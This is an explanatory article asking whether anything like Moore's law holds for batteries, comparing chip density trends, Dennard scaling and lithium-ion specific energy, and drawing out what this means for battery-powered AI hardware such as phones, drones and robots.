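# Does Moore's law extend to batteries, and what follows for AI hardware?

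## What Moore's law says, what a battery stores, and how the two are compared

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. A transistor is a tiny electrical switch, and a modern chip computes by turning billions of them on and off. A battery stores energy in chemical form and releases it as electricity. The energy batteries store per kilogram has also grown over the same decades, but much more slowly. Engineers and journalists have long asked whether anything like Moore's law holds for batteries. The question matters for artificial intelligence because AI models run not only in data centres, which draw power from the grid, but also in phones, robots and drones, which have to carry their energy with them.

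### Moore's observation and its revision

Gordon Moore ran research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip maker, and later co-founded Intel. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) explained how the cost of each component depends on how many are put on a chip. Adding components at first makes each one cheaper, because they share the same piece of silicon and the same package. Beyond a certain number, each one gets more expensive, because fewer of the finished chips work. The number of components that gave the lowest cost per component was about 50 in 1965. It had roughly doubled every year, and Moore expected it to keep doing so for at least ten more years, which would bring it to 65,000 by 1975.

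According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew his line through only five data points, covering 1959 to 1964.

The forecast held up well, and ten years later Moore analyzed what had caused the growth. Annual doubling since 1959 implied a 65,000-fold increase. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, credited a factor of about 20 to larger chips and about 32 to finer lines. Multiplied together, these give 640, which leaves a factor of about 100. Moore attributed the rest to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the chip's surface on wiring and insulation. By 1975 there was little waste left to remove, and he thought cleverness could add another factor of four at most. So he lowered the forecast to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade, which is the version people now call Moore's law. The 18-month figure that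 many writers quote comes from David House, an Intel executive, who was estimating chip performance rather than the number of transistors.

Moore's law is an empirical regularity about density and cost, not a law of physics, and Moore himself changed the rate after a decade. Mollick (2006) remarks that its reputation as a stable measure is odd given that change. The Computer History Museum describes the law as a self-fulfilling prophecy, since chip companies set their engineers the task of keeping up with it. The trend lasted for a little over 26 doublings, based on the counts in *Neuromorphic engineering* of 2,300 transistors on an early microprocessor and 200 billion in a modern graphics processor.

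### Energy, power and the units of a battery

Power is the rate at which energy is delivered or used. One watt is one joule per second, and a watt-hour (Wh) is the energy that one watt delivers in an hour, or 3,600 joules. A machine's run time equals its usable stored energy divided by its average power. For example, a phone that draws an average of 2 watts from a 10 Wh battery runs for five hours.

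Three quantities describe how well a battery stores energy. Specific energy is the energy per unit of mass, in watt-hours per kilogram (Wh/kg). Energy density is the energy per unit of volume, in watt-hours per litre (Wh/L). Many writers call both "energy density", so the unit is a safer guide than the name. The third quantity is price per kilowatt-hour (kWh, a thousand watt-hours). Specific power, in watts per kilogram, instead measures how fast a battery can deliver its energy, since a battery can store a lot but release it slowly.

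Lithium-ion batteries power nearly all the machines discussed here. IEEE's *Lithium-ion Batteries* puts commercial cells at 150 to 300 Wh/kg. Physics Today's *Lithium-ion battery pioneers awarded Chemistry Nobel* (2019) gives about 4 kg per kWh for the best ones, which is 250 Wh/kg. It lists typical capacities of 7 to 10 Wh for a phone, 40 to 70 Wh for a laptop, and tens of kilowatt-hours up to 100 for an electric car. Kothari (2026), in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*, reports that the research firm BloombergNEF found an average price of $117 per kWh in 2026.

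The table below applies the best batteries' 250 Wh/kg and the average price of $117 per kWh to three machines. The robot's 2 kWh is a round number chosen to simplify the arithmetic.

| Machine | Stored energy | Weight at 250 Wh/kg | Cost at $117 per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 10 Wh | 40 g | about $1 |
| Robot (illustrative) | 2 kWh | 8 kg | about $230 |
| Electric car | 50 kWh | 200 kg | about $5,900 |

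The weights leave out casing and cooling, and a phone maker buys single small cells at a different price, so these figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. They still show why we can't judge whether batteries are "good enough" by a single number. The phone's battery costs very little, but the space inside the case limits its size. For the car, price matters as much as weight. A walking robot must lift its 8 kg battery at every step, and a cheaper battery of the same weight would not help it walk longer.

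### One discharge of a lithium-ion cell

A cell is one sealed electrochemical unit. It has two electrodes, the anode (negative) and the cathode (positive), with a liquid called the electrolyte between them. A thin porous sheet, the separator, keeps the electrodes from touching. In a typical cell, the anode is graphite and the cathode is a metal oxide such as lithium cobalt oxide. Both materials are layered, with room for lithium between the layers.

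In a charged cell, the lithium sits in the graphite, with at most one lithium atom for every six carbon atoms. Switching the device on closes the circuit and starts the discharge. A lithium atom in the graphite gives up an electron and becomes a positively charged ion, which moves through the electrolyte and separator towards the cathode. Because the electrolyte conducts ions but not electrons, the electron instead flows out through a metal foil and along the device's wires, powering the screen or the chip on the way.

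In the cathode, the lithium ion moves between the oxide layers and the electron goes to a nearby metal atom. The two do not recombine into metallic lithium. As Physics Today explains, that would return the electron to the high-energy state it came from, and the cell would release no energy. Charging reverses this process.

The energy a battery delivers is the charge that flows multiplied by the voltage. The voltage is the drop in energy per unit of charge between anode and cathode, and the chemistry of the two electrodes fixes it at about 4 volts for this pair of materials. The charge depends on how many lithium ions move between the electrodes. A phone cell that delivers 2.5 ampere-hours at 4 volts stores 10 Wh, and emptying it moves about 6 × 10²² ions. Each ion needs a site in both electrodes. According to Physics Today, storing each electron takes one metal atom, two oxygen atoms and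 six carbon atoms. Storing more energy therefore takes either more material or a different material.

A pack consists of many cells plus casing, wiring, cooling and control electronics. Connecting cells in series adds their voltages, and connecting them in parallel adds their charge. The other parts add weight but store no energy, so a pack always has a lower specific energy than its cells. In an article for the American Physical Society (APS), the physicist Fred Schlachter gave a figure of about 0.3 megajoules per kilogram (83 Wh/kg) for the pack of the 2012 Chevrolet Volt, a plug-in hybrid car. That is well below the range for today's cells, partly because the Volt's battery is older and partly because the figure includes the weight of the whole pack. Comparing a cell from one year with a pack from another therefore gives the wrong rate of progress.

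### Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity that grows by the same percentage each year grows exponentially. If it starts at X₀ and grows at an annual rate g, then after t years it has reached

X(t) = X₀ × (1 + g)^t

and the time it takes to double is

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g).

If the specific energy of a battery rises by 5% a year, its doubling time T is 0.693 / 0.0488, or about 14 years. Moore's two-year doubling corresponds to growth of 41% a year. After twenty years at these rates, the battery stores 2.7 times as much energy per kilogram, while the chip has 1,024 times as many transistors.

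The annual growth rate between two measurements taken t years apart is the t-th root of the ratio of the later value to the earlier one, minus one. The rate depends a good deal on which two years are chosen, especially for batteries, because a new chemistry can bring a jump after years of small gains.

Comparing computers with batteries also requires measuring like with like. Big Think compares Fugaku, the fastest computer of 2021, with ENIAC, the fastest of 1945, and gets a factor of 100 trillion. It compares a Tesla battery with the lead-acid battery of a 1920 electric car and gets a factor of six per pound. It concludes that circuits have advanced ten trillion times further than batteries. But the computer figure is for whole machines, while the battery figure is per unit of weight. A bigger computer does more computing, just as a bigger battery stores more energy, so part of the ratio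 reflects how big a computer people were willing to build. A fairer comparison would use measures that don't depend on size, such as computations per joule and joules per kilogram, though the gap would still be very large.

### "No Moore's law for batteries"

Moore, who had trained as a physical chemist, wrote in the 1965 article that nothing limits the share of working chips in the way thermodynamic equilibrium often limits the yield of a chemical reaction. He also wrote that large capacitors and inductors would be hard to shrink because they store energy, which requires volume.

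Venkat Srinivasan, a battery researcher at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, examined the comparison in *A Moore's law for batteries?* (This Week in Batteries, 2010). A phone cell of the time stored about 180 Wh/kg. Its theoretical maximum, for a cell made only of the electrode material that takes up and releases lithium, was about 360 Wh/kg, so one doubling would have reached it. Better electrodes raise that maximum, but Srinivasan estimated that doubling every two years would break known physical laws in about eight years. Four doublings in that time would take a cell from 180 to 2,880 Wh/kg.

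The slogan comes from Schlachter, who had retired from the same laboratory. In his 2012 article for APS, he asked whether there was some kind of Moore's law for batteries. A year later, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, he stated flatly that there is none, in a passage that Scientific American's *Moore's Law and battery technology* quotes at length. His reason is that electrons take up no space on a chip, while ions take up space in a battery. In October 2014, Christopher Mims, a technology columnist at the *Wall Street Journal*, opened a column with the slogan, which then reached a much wider public.

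The software engineer David Herron replied to Schlachter in Long Tail Pipe's *There is a Moore's Law for batteries* (2013) that batteries do double, only over perhaps ten years or more. Herron is right about the arithmetic. Mims, in a column quoted in Conversable Economist's *Better Batteries* (2015), denies that battery capacity grows exponentially, then says that it rises a few percent in a good year. Steady growth of a few percent a year is exponential, and at 3% capacity doubles in about 23 years. The slogan is therefore meaningful only as a claim about the rate of growth, or about whether some mechanism keeps the growth going.

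The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Moore's Law Doesn't Apply to Clean Technologies* (2015) argues that chips and batteries improve through different mechanisms. Transistors work better when they are smaller, so engineers had a physical reason to expect progress on a schedule. Battery costs fall as factories gain experience, at a pace that depends on how many batteries they make. This argument emphasizes physics more than Moore did. His 1965 argument was mostly about cost, though he also noted that smaller circuits could run faster for the same power per unit area.

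People can also reach opposite conclusions about whether batteries are improving quickly, depending on whether they look at price or weight. Conversable Economist cites a survey of electric-car battery costs by Björn Nykvist and Måns Nilsson, which found that the market leaders' packs already cost about $300 per kWh. A few years earlier, the standard figure had been $700 or more.

### Machines that carry their energy and machines that do not

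Some AI hardware has only the energy stored in its battery, such as a phone that runs a language model, a drone that steers by camera, or a robot that works away from a socket. For these devices the useful measure is computing per charge, the number of operations a device can perform on one full battery. It equals stored energy multiplied by operations per joule, so halving the energy per operation helps exactly as much as doubling the energy stored. According to Conversable Economist, most of the gain in phone and laptop battery life came from devices that draw less power, not from better batteries. More efficient chips can do only so much for a robot or drone, because the motors also draw on the battery and a better chip doesn't make the body lighter.

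A data centre, by contrast, draws its power continuously from the grid. Many data centres also have batteries, and Kothari lists AI data centres among the places where companies now install large storage systems. Because those batteries stand on the ground, their weight hardly matters, but their price still does.

The remaining questions are how large the gap between chips and batteries is in comparable units, why it exists, and which machines it constrains.

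## How fast chips and batteries have improved

### Stored energy since 1884

*A functional approach for studying technological progress* (Koh and Magee, 2008) measures the progress of energy and information technology in comparable units over more than a century. It sorts technologies by what they do (store, transport or transform) and by what they do it to (energy or information), so a battery is the counterpart of a magnetic disk, and an engine is the counterpart of a calculator.

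Each of their metrics divides an output that people want by an input that limits it. For energy storage, the output is watt-hours and the inputs are kilograms, litres and inflation-adjusted dollars. They call watt-hours per kilogram "energy storage density" and watt-hours per litre "stored specific energy", which reverses the standard terms.

The figures for energy by weight and volume run from 1884, in the early years of the lead-acid battery, to around 2005. The cost figures start in 1950. For each period, Koh and Magee kept the highest value they could find, so their trend follows the best batteries rather than typical ones. An exponential curve fitted the points better than a straight line. For energy per kilogram, the curve accounted for 94% of the variation, against 67% for the line.

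Stored energy rose by 2.8% a year per kilogram, 3.7% per litre and 3.1% per dollar, while information technology improved by about 19% to 37% a year. The 2.8% has a margin of error of 0.4 percentage points, which puts the doubling time between 22 and 29 years. The per-dollar figure is much less certain, with a margin of 1.3 points and a doubling time between 16 and 39 years. It probably describes lead-acid batteries more than lithium-ion, since lead-acid still stored the most energy per dollar in 2005.

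Koh and Magee saw no levelling off over the 120 years, and no visible break in the trend when lithium batteries overtook lead-acid. Nobody had noticed the battery trend before, so nobody could have been aiming for it. Koh and Magee conclude that self-fulfilling prophecies can't be the general explanation for steady exponential progress, though Moore's law may still have helped chips improve by becoming one.

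Some other ways of storing energy improved much faster than batteries. The energy stored per kilogram grew 11.1% a year for flywheels, which store energy in a spinning mass, in data that start around 1970. It grew 14.8% a year for capacitors, which store energy in an electric field. But the best flywheel held 117 Wh/kg when the best battery held 190, and capacitors held only about a hundredth as much as batteries. If these rates had continued, flywheels would have overtaken batteries around 2011, but they did not. A steep trend that starts from a low level and covers only a few decades is therefore weak evidence about future progress.

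A shorter record of rechargeable batteries gives nearly the same result as the long one. Their energy density rose by an average of about 3% a year over the six decades to about 2010, when lithium-ion cells held around 210 Wh/kg. The shorter record is consistent with the long one but doesn't independently confirm it, because the two must cover many of the same batteries.

### Thirty years at these rates

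The table below turns Koh and Magee's rates into doubling times, and into the factor by which each quantity would grow in thirty years.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy stored per kilogram | 2.8% | 25 years | 2.3 times |
| Energy stored per dollar | 3.1% | 23 years | 2.5 times |
| Energy stored per litre | 3.7% | 19 years | 3.0 times |
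| Information stored per unit of volume | 20.8% | 3.7 years | 290 times |
| Calculations per second per dollar | 30.9% | 2.6 years | 3,200 times |
| Calculations per second | 36.8% | 2.2 years | 12,000 times |

The widest gap is between calculations per second and energy per kilogram, at about 5,300 to 1 after thirty years, but like the comparison of Fugaku with ENIAC, it partly reflects the size of the computers. The fairest comparison is between information per unit of volume and energy per litre, since both describe storage and neither depends on size. That gap is about 100 to 1, which would still reduce a bookcase of data to a few pages while a battery shrank to a third of its volume.

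The computing figures also depend more on how we interpret the growth rates. Koh and Magee took their percentages from fitted exponential curves. If we read them as continuous rates rather than yearly gains, calculations per second double every 1.9 years and grow about 62,000-fold in thirty years. The battery figures barely change, because the two readings differ much less at 3% growth than at 37%.

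The computing series starts in 1890, long before the transistor, so Koh and Magee regard Moore's law as the continuation of an older trend. Their rate of 36.8% a year is close to the 41% that a two-year doubling implies. They say computing has improved faster than energy technology partly because handling energy involves unavoidable losses, and partly because engineers can easily improve the parts of an information system separately.

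### Lithium-ion cells since 1991

Lithium-ion batteries went on sale in 1991, so they make up only the last part of Koh and Magee's data. Ziegler and Trancik (2020) covered this era in much more detail in *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*. They collected 1,716 records of individual cells from 1990 to 2019 and used the rated values of commercial cells to trace how performance changed.

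The 98th percentile, the value that only 2% of cells exceeded, is used for each year instead of the maximum because a single unusual product could move a series of maximums. By this measure, specific energy rose from about 80 Wh/kg in 1991 to over 250 in 2018, and energy density from about 200 Wh/L to over 700. Specific energy grew about 4.3% a year and energy density about 4.7%, which means they doubled every 16 and 15 years respectively. Lithium-ion cells have improved about one and a half times as fast per kilogram as batteries have since 1884, but still far more slowly than Moore's law.

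Specific energy probably grew unevenly within this era. Koh and Magee's best battery of 2005 held 190 Wh/kg. If we place that figure between the two ends of Ziegler and Trancik's series, specific energy grew by 6.4% a year until 2005 and by 2.1% a year from 2005 to 2018. The exact split is uncertain because the two teams chose their cells differently, but a slowdown is plausible because the figure of 210 Wh/kg for about 2010 is close to what 2.1% annual growth from 2005 would give.

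All of these figures are for cells. Ziegler and Trancik (2021) explain in the supplement to the published version of their study that they left out packs because packs vary so much in construction and components. Comparing a 1991 cell at 80 Wh/kg with the 2012 Chevrolet Volt's pack at 83 Wh/kg would wrongly suggest that batteries had barely improved in 21 years.

### The best cells on sale in 2026

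Most cells on sale store much less energy per kilogram than the best ones. Nepal and Dhakal (2026), in *Silicon Anodes for Next‐Generation Li‐Ion Batteries*, put today's commercial lithium-ion cells at 150 to 250 Wh/kg. The best cells on sale now replace the graphite in the anode with silicon, which can hold far more lithium for its weight.

Amprius, a California company that supplies makers of drones and high-altitude aircraft, sells cells of this kind. Its *Product Portfolio* (2026) lists three that reach 450 Wh/kg, nearly twice the upper end of the ordinary range. But these cells wear out quickly. The table shows how many times a cell can be fully charged and discharged before its capacity falls to 80% of the original.

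| Amprius cell | Wh/kg | Wh/L | Full cycles to 80% capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-high energy (three models) | 450 | 950–1,000 | 125–150 |
| High energy | 400 | 875 | 300 |
| Balanced energy and power | 340 | 770 | 700 |
| Long cycle life | 315 | 680 | 1,400 |

The real trade-off is probably steeper than this, because Amprius rated the 450 Wh/kg cells at a slower pace, with about five hours for each charge and each discharge, compared with about one hour for the 340 and 315 Wh/kg cells. Over its life, a kilogram of the long-life cells delivers more than six times as much energy as a kilogram of the 450 Wh/kg cells. The lighter battery may be better for a drone that flies a few dozen important missions, but a robot that works every day would wear it out in months.

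The data sheets for the 450 Wh/kg cells are also marked as preliminary, and one still lacked performance curves because tests were under way. Amprius' 21700 cell, a standard cylinder about 21 mm wide and 70 mm long, is a more settled product. It stores 315 Wh/kg and 860 Wh/L, and lasts 500 cycles.

Batteries may soon improve further. According to Military Aerospace's *Amprius introduces SiCore 500*, Amprius has a cell rated at 500 Wh/kg, which it can make on ordinary lithium-ion production equipment and expected to start selling in the last quarter of 2026. Earlier cells at that level needed special materials and construction. Nepal and Dhakal, who are more cautious about silicon batteries in general, think silicon can realistically deliver about 400 Wh/kg today. They see routes to 500, but regard lasting 1,000 cycles at 500 Wh/kg as a major unsolved problem.

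### Why published growth rates run from 3% to 8%

With these figures it is possible to get very different growth rates for specific energy without making any mistake in the arithmetic.

| Comparison | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Best batteries, 1884 to 2005 | 2.8% | 25 years |
| Near-best lithium-ion cells, 1991 to 2018 (80 to 250 Wh/kg) | 4.3% | 16 years |
| 1991 to an ordinary good cell of 2026 (80 to 250 Wh/kg) | 3.3% | 21 years |
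| 1991 to a long-life silicon cell of 2026 (80 to 315 Wh/kg) | 4.0% | 18 years |
| 1991 to the highest-energy cell of 2026 (80 to 450 Wh/kg) | 5.1% | 14 years |
| 2018 to the highest-energy cell of 2026 (250 to 450 Wh/kg) | 7.6% | 9 years |

The growth rate depends most on the period chosen. The last row covers only eight years, which include the arrival of silicon anodes. It also compares the 98th percentile of a whole market with the top of one manufacturer's catalogue. Replacing the 450 Wh/kg cell with the long-life one lowers growth since 2018 from 7.6% to 2.9% a year. So anyone who says that battery improvement has recently sped up should also say how many cycles the new battery lasts.

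The row that ends with an ordinary good cell slightly understates progress, because it starts from one of the best cells of 1991. Measuring by volume instead of weight, which is right for a phone but not for a drone, adds about half a percentage point to the rate of improvement for lithium-ion cells.

The highest figure cited is harder to reconcile with the data. Battery University's *BU-103a* says lithium-ion capacity grew 8% a year for two decades and then slowed, and contrasts this with Moore's law. Growth of 8% a year for twenty years would have multiplied capacity by 4.7, from 80 Wh/kg in 1991 to about 370 Wh/kg in 2011, far above the 210 Wh/kg that cells held at the time.

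One possible explanation is that the 8% is a share of the original capacity, added each year without compounding. Twenty such additions multiply the starting value by 2.6, giving 208 Wh/kg, which is almost exactly the actual figure and equals a compound rate of 4.9%. If this reading is correct, the 8% and the rates of 4% to 5% describe the same progress, and only the compound rates are comparable with Moore's law.

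The evidence best supports growth of 3% to 4% a year in the specific energy of cells that last for years in use. Including short-lived cells raises the estimate to about 5%.

### Waves in chip density

The comparison so far treats chip improvement as smooth. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, tested this with data on Fairchild and Intel chips from 1959 to 2013. They counted transistors per square millimetre instead of per chip to exclude the effect of chip area, which doubled every 8.3 years in their data. Like specific energy, transistor density doesn't depend on the size of the product.

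Moore's law in its usual form can be fitted with one exponential rate for the early years and a slower one from 1973. In this fit, the number of transistors per chip doubled every 14 months at first and every 25 months later, close to Moore's own figures. Density doubled more slowly, every 17 months and later every 33 months. After 1973, density therefore grew by about 29% a year, compared with the 41% needed to double every two years. Larger chips helped to make up the difference in transistor counts.

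The exponential curves also missed systematically. For example, every point from 1999 onwards lay above the line, whereas random errors would have fallen on both sides. Burg and Ausubel found that a series of six S-shaped curves, which rise steeply and then level off, fitted best, even on a statistical criterion that penalizes extra parameters. In each curve, transistor density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly changed for at least three. Transistors shrank quickly for only about two thirds of the period.

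Burg and Ausubel link the waves to particular inventions. The first commercial transistor made flat on the surface of the silicon came out in 1959, at the start of the first wave. Intel's early microprocessors, which used a new silicon part to switch each transistor, came out as the third wave began. The sixth wave may reflect the deep-ultraviolet lasers that chip makers adopted in the 1990s to print finer patterns.

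The count of six steps is uncertain. The data include only the densest product of each year from a single line of companies, and companies release processors in generations, so some steps are bound to appear. The procedure that set the starting values for the fit also searched for steep rises followed by flat stretches. The finding that growth was uneven is more secure than the exact count. Burg and Ausubel also report that miniaturization has slowed substantially since 2000. Their series stops in 2013 because Intel then stopped publishing the figures they needed.

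### Transistor density in 2025 and 2026

More recent figures come from the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips that other companies design. The relevant generations of its manufacturing process are, from oldest to newest, N5, N3E, N2, A16 and A14. N2 has been in volume production since the last quarter of 2025, according to Hardwareluxx's *N2X tritt in den Hintergrund*.

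The next steps are small. A16 increases transistor density by only 7% to 10% over N2, according to *TSMCのA16プロセスの詳細が判明！* (大原, 2026). Much of its benefit comes from moving the power wiring to the back of the chip. A14 is the next full generation. *TSMCも次世代「CFET」の全貌を披露！* (大原, 2026) reports that it increases the density of logic, the circuits that do the computing, by 23% over N2. A14 is on schedule, according to *TSMC says A14 process on track for 2028 volume production* (Chen, 2026).

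A gain of 23% between late 2025 and some time in 2028 is 7% to 10% a year, or a doubling time of 7.5 to 10 years. The next step is no faster, since TSMC plans to offer A13, a version of A14 that takes up 6% less area, in 2029.

SRAM, the fast memory where these chips keep the data they are working on, has improved more slowly. Le Comptoir du Hardware's *TSMC A14* (2026) notes that the area of TSMC's SRAM cells has barely changed since N5 in 2020. Hardwareluxx gives the gains in density as 6% from N5 to N3E and 11% from N3E to N2. Together these make 18% in a little over five years, or about 3% a year, which is about as slow as the growth of the energy in a battery.

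A14 should end this flat stretch by fitting 28% more SRAM than N2 into the same area. Even then, SRAM density would have grown by an average of only about 5% a year from 2020 to 2028. The energy stored per kilogram of lithium-ion cell has grown at about the same rate since 1991, if we count the 450 Wh/kg cells.

The number of transistors in a product can still grow. Chip makers can use more silicon or stack chips, as TSMC plans to do with pairs of A14 chips from 2029. Chips also become more efficient without becoming much denser, and efficiency matters more than density for a device that runs on a battery. But the density of TSMC's current and planned chips no longer doubles every two years.

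### Steps in chips and steps in batteries

Chips and batteries both advance when a new method replaces one that has little room left to improve. For chips this has usually been a new way of making transistors, and for batteries a new chemistry. The two technologies differ in the size of each step and the time between steps.

From 1991 to 2026, the energy that lithium-ion cells store per kilogram rose by a factor of 5.6, even counting cells that last only 150 cycles. A single wave of chip improvement in Burg and Ausubel's data brought at least a tenfold gain in about six years. At 2.8% a year, batteries need 83 years for a tenfold gain. Koh and Magee saw no breaks when the leading battery chemistry changed, perhaps also because the steps were so small. A doubling hardly stands out on a chart that covers more than a century.

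New chemistries have also been slow to reach the market. Koh and Magee date the invention of the nickel-cadmium battery to 1899 and its commercial introduction to 1949. Lithium-ion went from invention to sale in roughly a decade, but in the 35 years since then, manufacturers have improved lithium-ion cells rather than replaced them.

Earlier periods of flat chip density all ended, so the current slow period may too, but TSMC's published plans don't show it ending by 2029. Until then, the density of TSMC's logic chips will grow about twice as fast as the specific energy of batteries. Calculations per second once grew thirteen times as fast as specific energy.

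## Why transistors could shrink for decades and charge carriers cannot

Chips and batteries both work by moving electric charge. In a chip the charge is only a signal, so engineers can use less of it and still get the same answer. In a battery the moving charge delivers the energy, so a battery that moves half as much charge at the same voltage stores half as much energy. This explains much, but not all, of the gap between the two growth rates.

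### How little charge a bit needs

A chip represents a 0 or a 1 as a low or a high voltage, and the exact value doesn't matter. *Physical Limits to Modularity* (Whitney, 2002) gives the example of a chip that runs on 5 volts and treats anything up to 0.5 volts as a 0 and anything from 4.5 volts as a 1.

A transistor has a gate that controls whether current flows through a channel, and a thin layer of insulation separates the two. Charging the gate raises its voltage, and the channel conducts once that voltage passes a threshold. The gate, insulation and channel form a capacitor, a device that holds charge. Its capacitance C is the charge it holds per volt, so bringing the gate to voltage V takes a charge of CV. The power supply delivers that charge at voltage V, so it supplies an energy of CV². Half of this energy turns into heat while the gate charges, and the other half when it discharges.

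A bit doesn't require a particular capacitance (C) or voltage (V). A smaller gate needs less charge to switch its smaller channel, and the result of the calculation stays the same. The Landauer limit sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, but chips still use far more than that. Electrons don't prevent shrinking either, because they have practically no mass or size compared with the atoms around them, according to Semiconductor Engineering.

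### Dennard scaling

Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, worked out with Gaensslen and other colleagues what happens when a transistor shrinks in every dimension at once (*Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, 1974). They divided the voltages and every length, including the thickness of the insulation, by the same factor k. They also multiplied by k the concentration of the impurities that control how silicon conducts. The electric field is voltage divided by distance, so it stays the same, and electrons move through the smaller transistor at the same speed as before.

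Capacitance is proportional to gate area divided by insulation thickness. The area falls by k² and the thickness by k, so C falls by k. The current also falls by k, because electrons at the same density move at the same speed through a narrower channel. The delay is the time this current takes to move the charge CV. The last column of the table uses k = 1.4, which halves a transistor's area.

| Quantity | Formula | Change | With k = 1.4 |
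|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a transistor | length × width | 1/k² | 0.51 |
| Capacitance | gate area / insulation thickness | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Switching energy | CV² | 1/k³ | 0.36 |
| Delay | CV / current | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Power per transistor | switching energy / delay | 1/k² | 0.51 |
| Power per unit area | power / area | 1 | 1 |

Dennard scaling was so valuable because it did not increase the heat produced in a given area, as the last row shows. Each step let chip makers fit twice as many transistors into that area and run them 1.4 times as fast, so the chip did 2.8 times as much computing for the same power.

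Dennard and colleagues tested the rule with k = 5. They compared a transistor with a 5-micrometre channel, typical of products at the time, to one with a 1-micrometre channel and insulation 20 nanometres thick instead of 100. When they multiplied the small transistor's voltages and currents by five, its curves nearly matched those of the large one. They thought the exact match in current was partly luck, because they were unsure of the precise channel length. But the threshold voltage also fell by a factor of five, as the rule required. A transistor scaled down this far needs 125 times less energy to switch.

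### Why voltage stopped falling

Dennard and colleagues pointed out in the same paper that one property of the transistor did not scale. Below its threshold voltage, a transistor still leaks a little current, because heat gives a few electrons enough energy to cross the channel. This leakage depends exponentially on voltage, and at room temperature, cutting it to a tenth takes a voltage change of at least 60 millivolts. *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era* (2025) derives this minimum from the thermal energy of electrons, which doesn't change when the transistor shrinks. In an ideal transistor, lowering the threshold by 120 millivolts therefore multiplies the leakage by 100.

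Dennard and colleagues considered cooling the chip, since dividing the absolute temperature by k would restore the scaling. For k = 5, the chip would have to run at about −213 °C. Electrons would then move more easily through the silicon, which would upset the scaling of the current. Leakage was a small problem in 1974 anyway, because the conventional transistor had a threshold of about 2 volts and engineers had plenty of room to lower it.

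Chip makers used up that room in about three decades, though they didn't follow Dennard's rule closely. In *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, Horowitz, Alon and colleagues traced the supply voltage of microprocessors from the 1980s to 2005. It stayed at 5 volts for four generations, while the smallest features shrank from 2 micrometres to 0.5. Meanwhile, chip makers saved power by adopting a type of circuit that used about a tenth as much. From the mid-1990s the voltage fell in step with feature size, at about 10 volts per micrometre, until features reached 130 nanometres and the voltage about 1.3 volts. After that it hardly fell. Power per unit area rose 30-fold, mainly because designers doubled clock speeds with each generation, when scaling allowed an increase of only 1.4 times.

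By the next generation, with 90-nanometre features and supplies of 1 to 1.2 volts, leakage accounted for a significant part of the power in fast, hot chips, according to Dennard (2006). Designers accepted some leakage on purpose. A higher threshold voltage reduces leakage, but the chip then needs a higher supply voltage to run at the same speed, and switching energy rises with the square of the supply voltage. Horowitz and colleagues report that the best compromise is when leakage power is about 30% of switching power.

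With the voltage fixed, shrinking a transistor by a factor of 1.4 cuts its switching energy by only 29%, because only the capacitance falls. Under Dennard scaling, the voltage fell too, and the saving was 64%. Twice as many transistors running at an unchanged speed now produce 1.4 times as much heat per unit area. Chip makers therefore stopped raising clock speeds much, and they leave parts of a chip, called dark silicon, idle at any given moment.

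The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that without Dennard scaling, chip makers could not have kept adding transistors for decades, because the chips would eventually have melted. That claim is too strict for the period since 2005, when transistor counts kept rising without it. But chips can no longer run all their transistors at full speed at once.

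### The fixed mass of a charge carrier

A battery designer can't make the same trade. For every electron that leaves through the wire, an ion has to cross the cell to keep both electrodes neutral, according to Physics Today. Without the ions, charge would build up and stop the current almost at once. The electrodes also need other atoms to hold the ions. In a cell with graphite and lithium cobalt oxide, these are carbon, cobalt and oxygen, and storing one mole of electrons (6 × 10²³) takes 170 grams of active material, of which only 7 grams are lithium.

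A grain of graphite with half as many atoms holds half as much lithium, so dividing the material more finely doesn't increase the energy a battery can store. A reader of This Week in Batteries asked Srinivasan about electrodes with more surface area. He replied that they can deliver energy faster but store no more of it, and that they also speed up unwanted reactions.

The specific energy of any chemistry follows from its reaction. One mole of electrons carries a charge of F = 96,485 coulombs. If the reaction moves n moles of electrons through a voltage U, it delivers nFU joules. Let M be the mass in grams of all the active material that takes part. Then nFU/M is the energy in joules per gram, which is the same as kilojoules per kilogram. One watt-hour is 3.6 kilojoules, so the specific energy in Wh/kg is

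E = nFU / (3.6M).

This is the theoretical ceiling, the specific energy of a cell made only of active material. Real cells fall well short of it because they also need foil, electrolyte and casing. Raising the ceiling takes a higher voltage or less mass per electron. Moore's law had no counterpart to M, because a transistor didn't need to contain a particular number of atoms.

### Ceilings for two lithium cells

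For lithium cobalt oxide and graphite, n is 1, U is about 3.6 volts and M is 170 grams, which gives 568 Wh/kg. But the formula assumes that all the lithium leaves the cathode. Only about half can leave without damaging the layers that hold it, so lithium cobalt oxide delivers about 140 milliampere-hours per gram (mAh/g) instead of the theoretical 274. Graphite's capacity is 372 mAh/g, according to *Growth Mechanism of Micro/Nano Metal Dendrites*.

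With these capacities, storing one ampere-hour takes 7.1 grams of cathode material and 2.7 grams of graphite, or 9.8 grams in total. At an average of 3.7 volts, those 9.8 grams store 3.7 Wh, or about 376 Wh/kg, which is close to the 360 Wh/kg that Srinivasan used in 2010.

The cathode makes up 73% of this weight. Even if the anode weighed nothing, the ceiling would rise only to 518 Wh/kg. Abraham (2015) identifies the capacity of cathode materials as the limit on lithium-ion batteries and argues that much better batteries need reactants with a very low mass per electron.

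With a better pair of electrodes, the same calculation gives a ceiling of about 720 Wh/kg, nearly twice the previous one. A nickel-rich cathode delivers about 200 mAh/g at 3.8 volts, and an anode of pure lithium metal, which needs no host material, holds 3,860 mAh/g. One ampere-hour therefore takes 5.0 grams of cathode material and only 0.26 grams of lithium.

This improvement can happen only once. Lithium metal makes up just 5% of the active weight, so no further change to the anode could raise the ceiling above 760 Wh/kg. After that, all progress has to come from the cathode.

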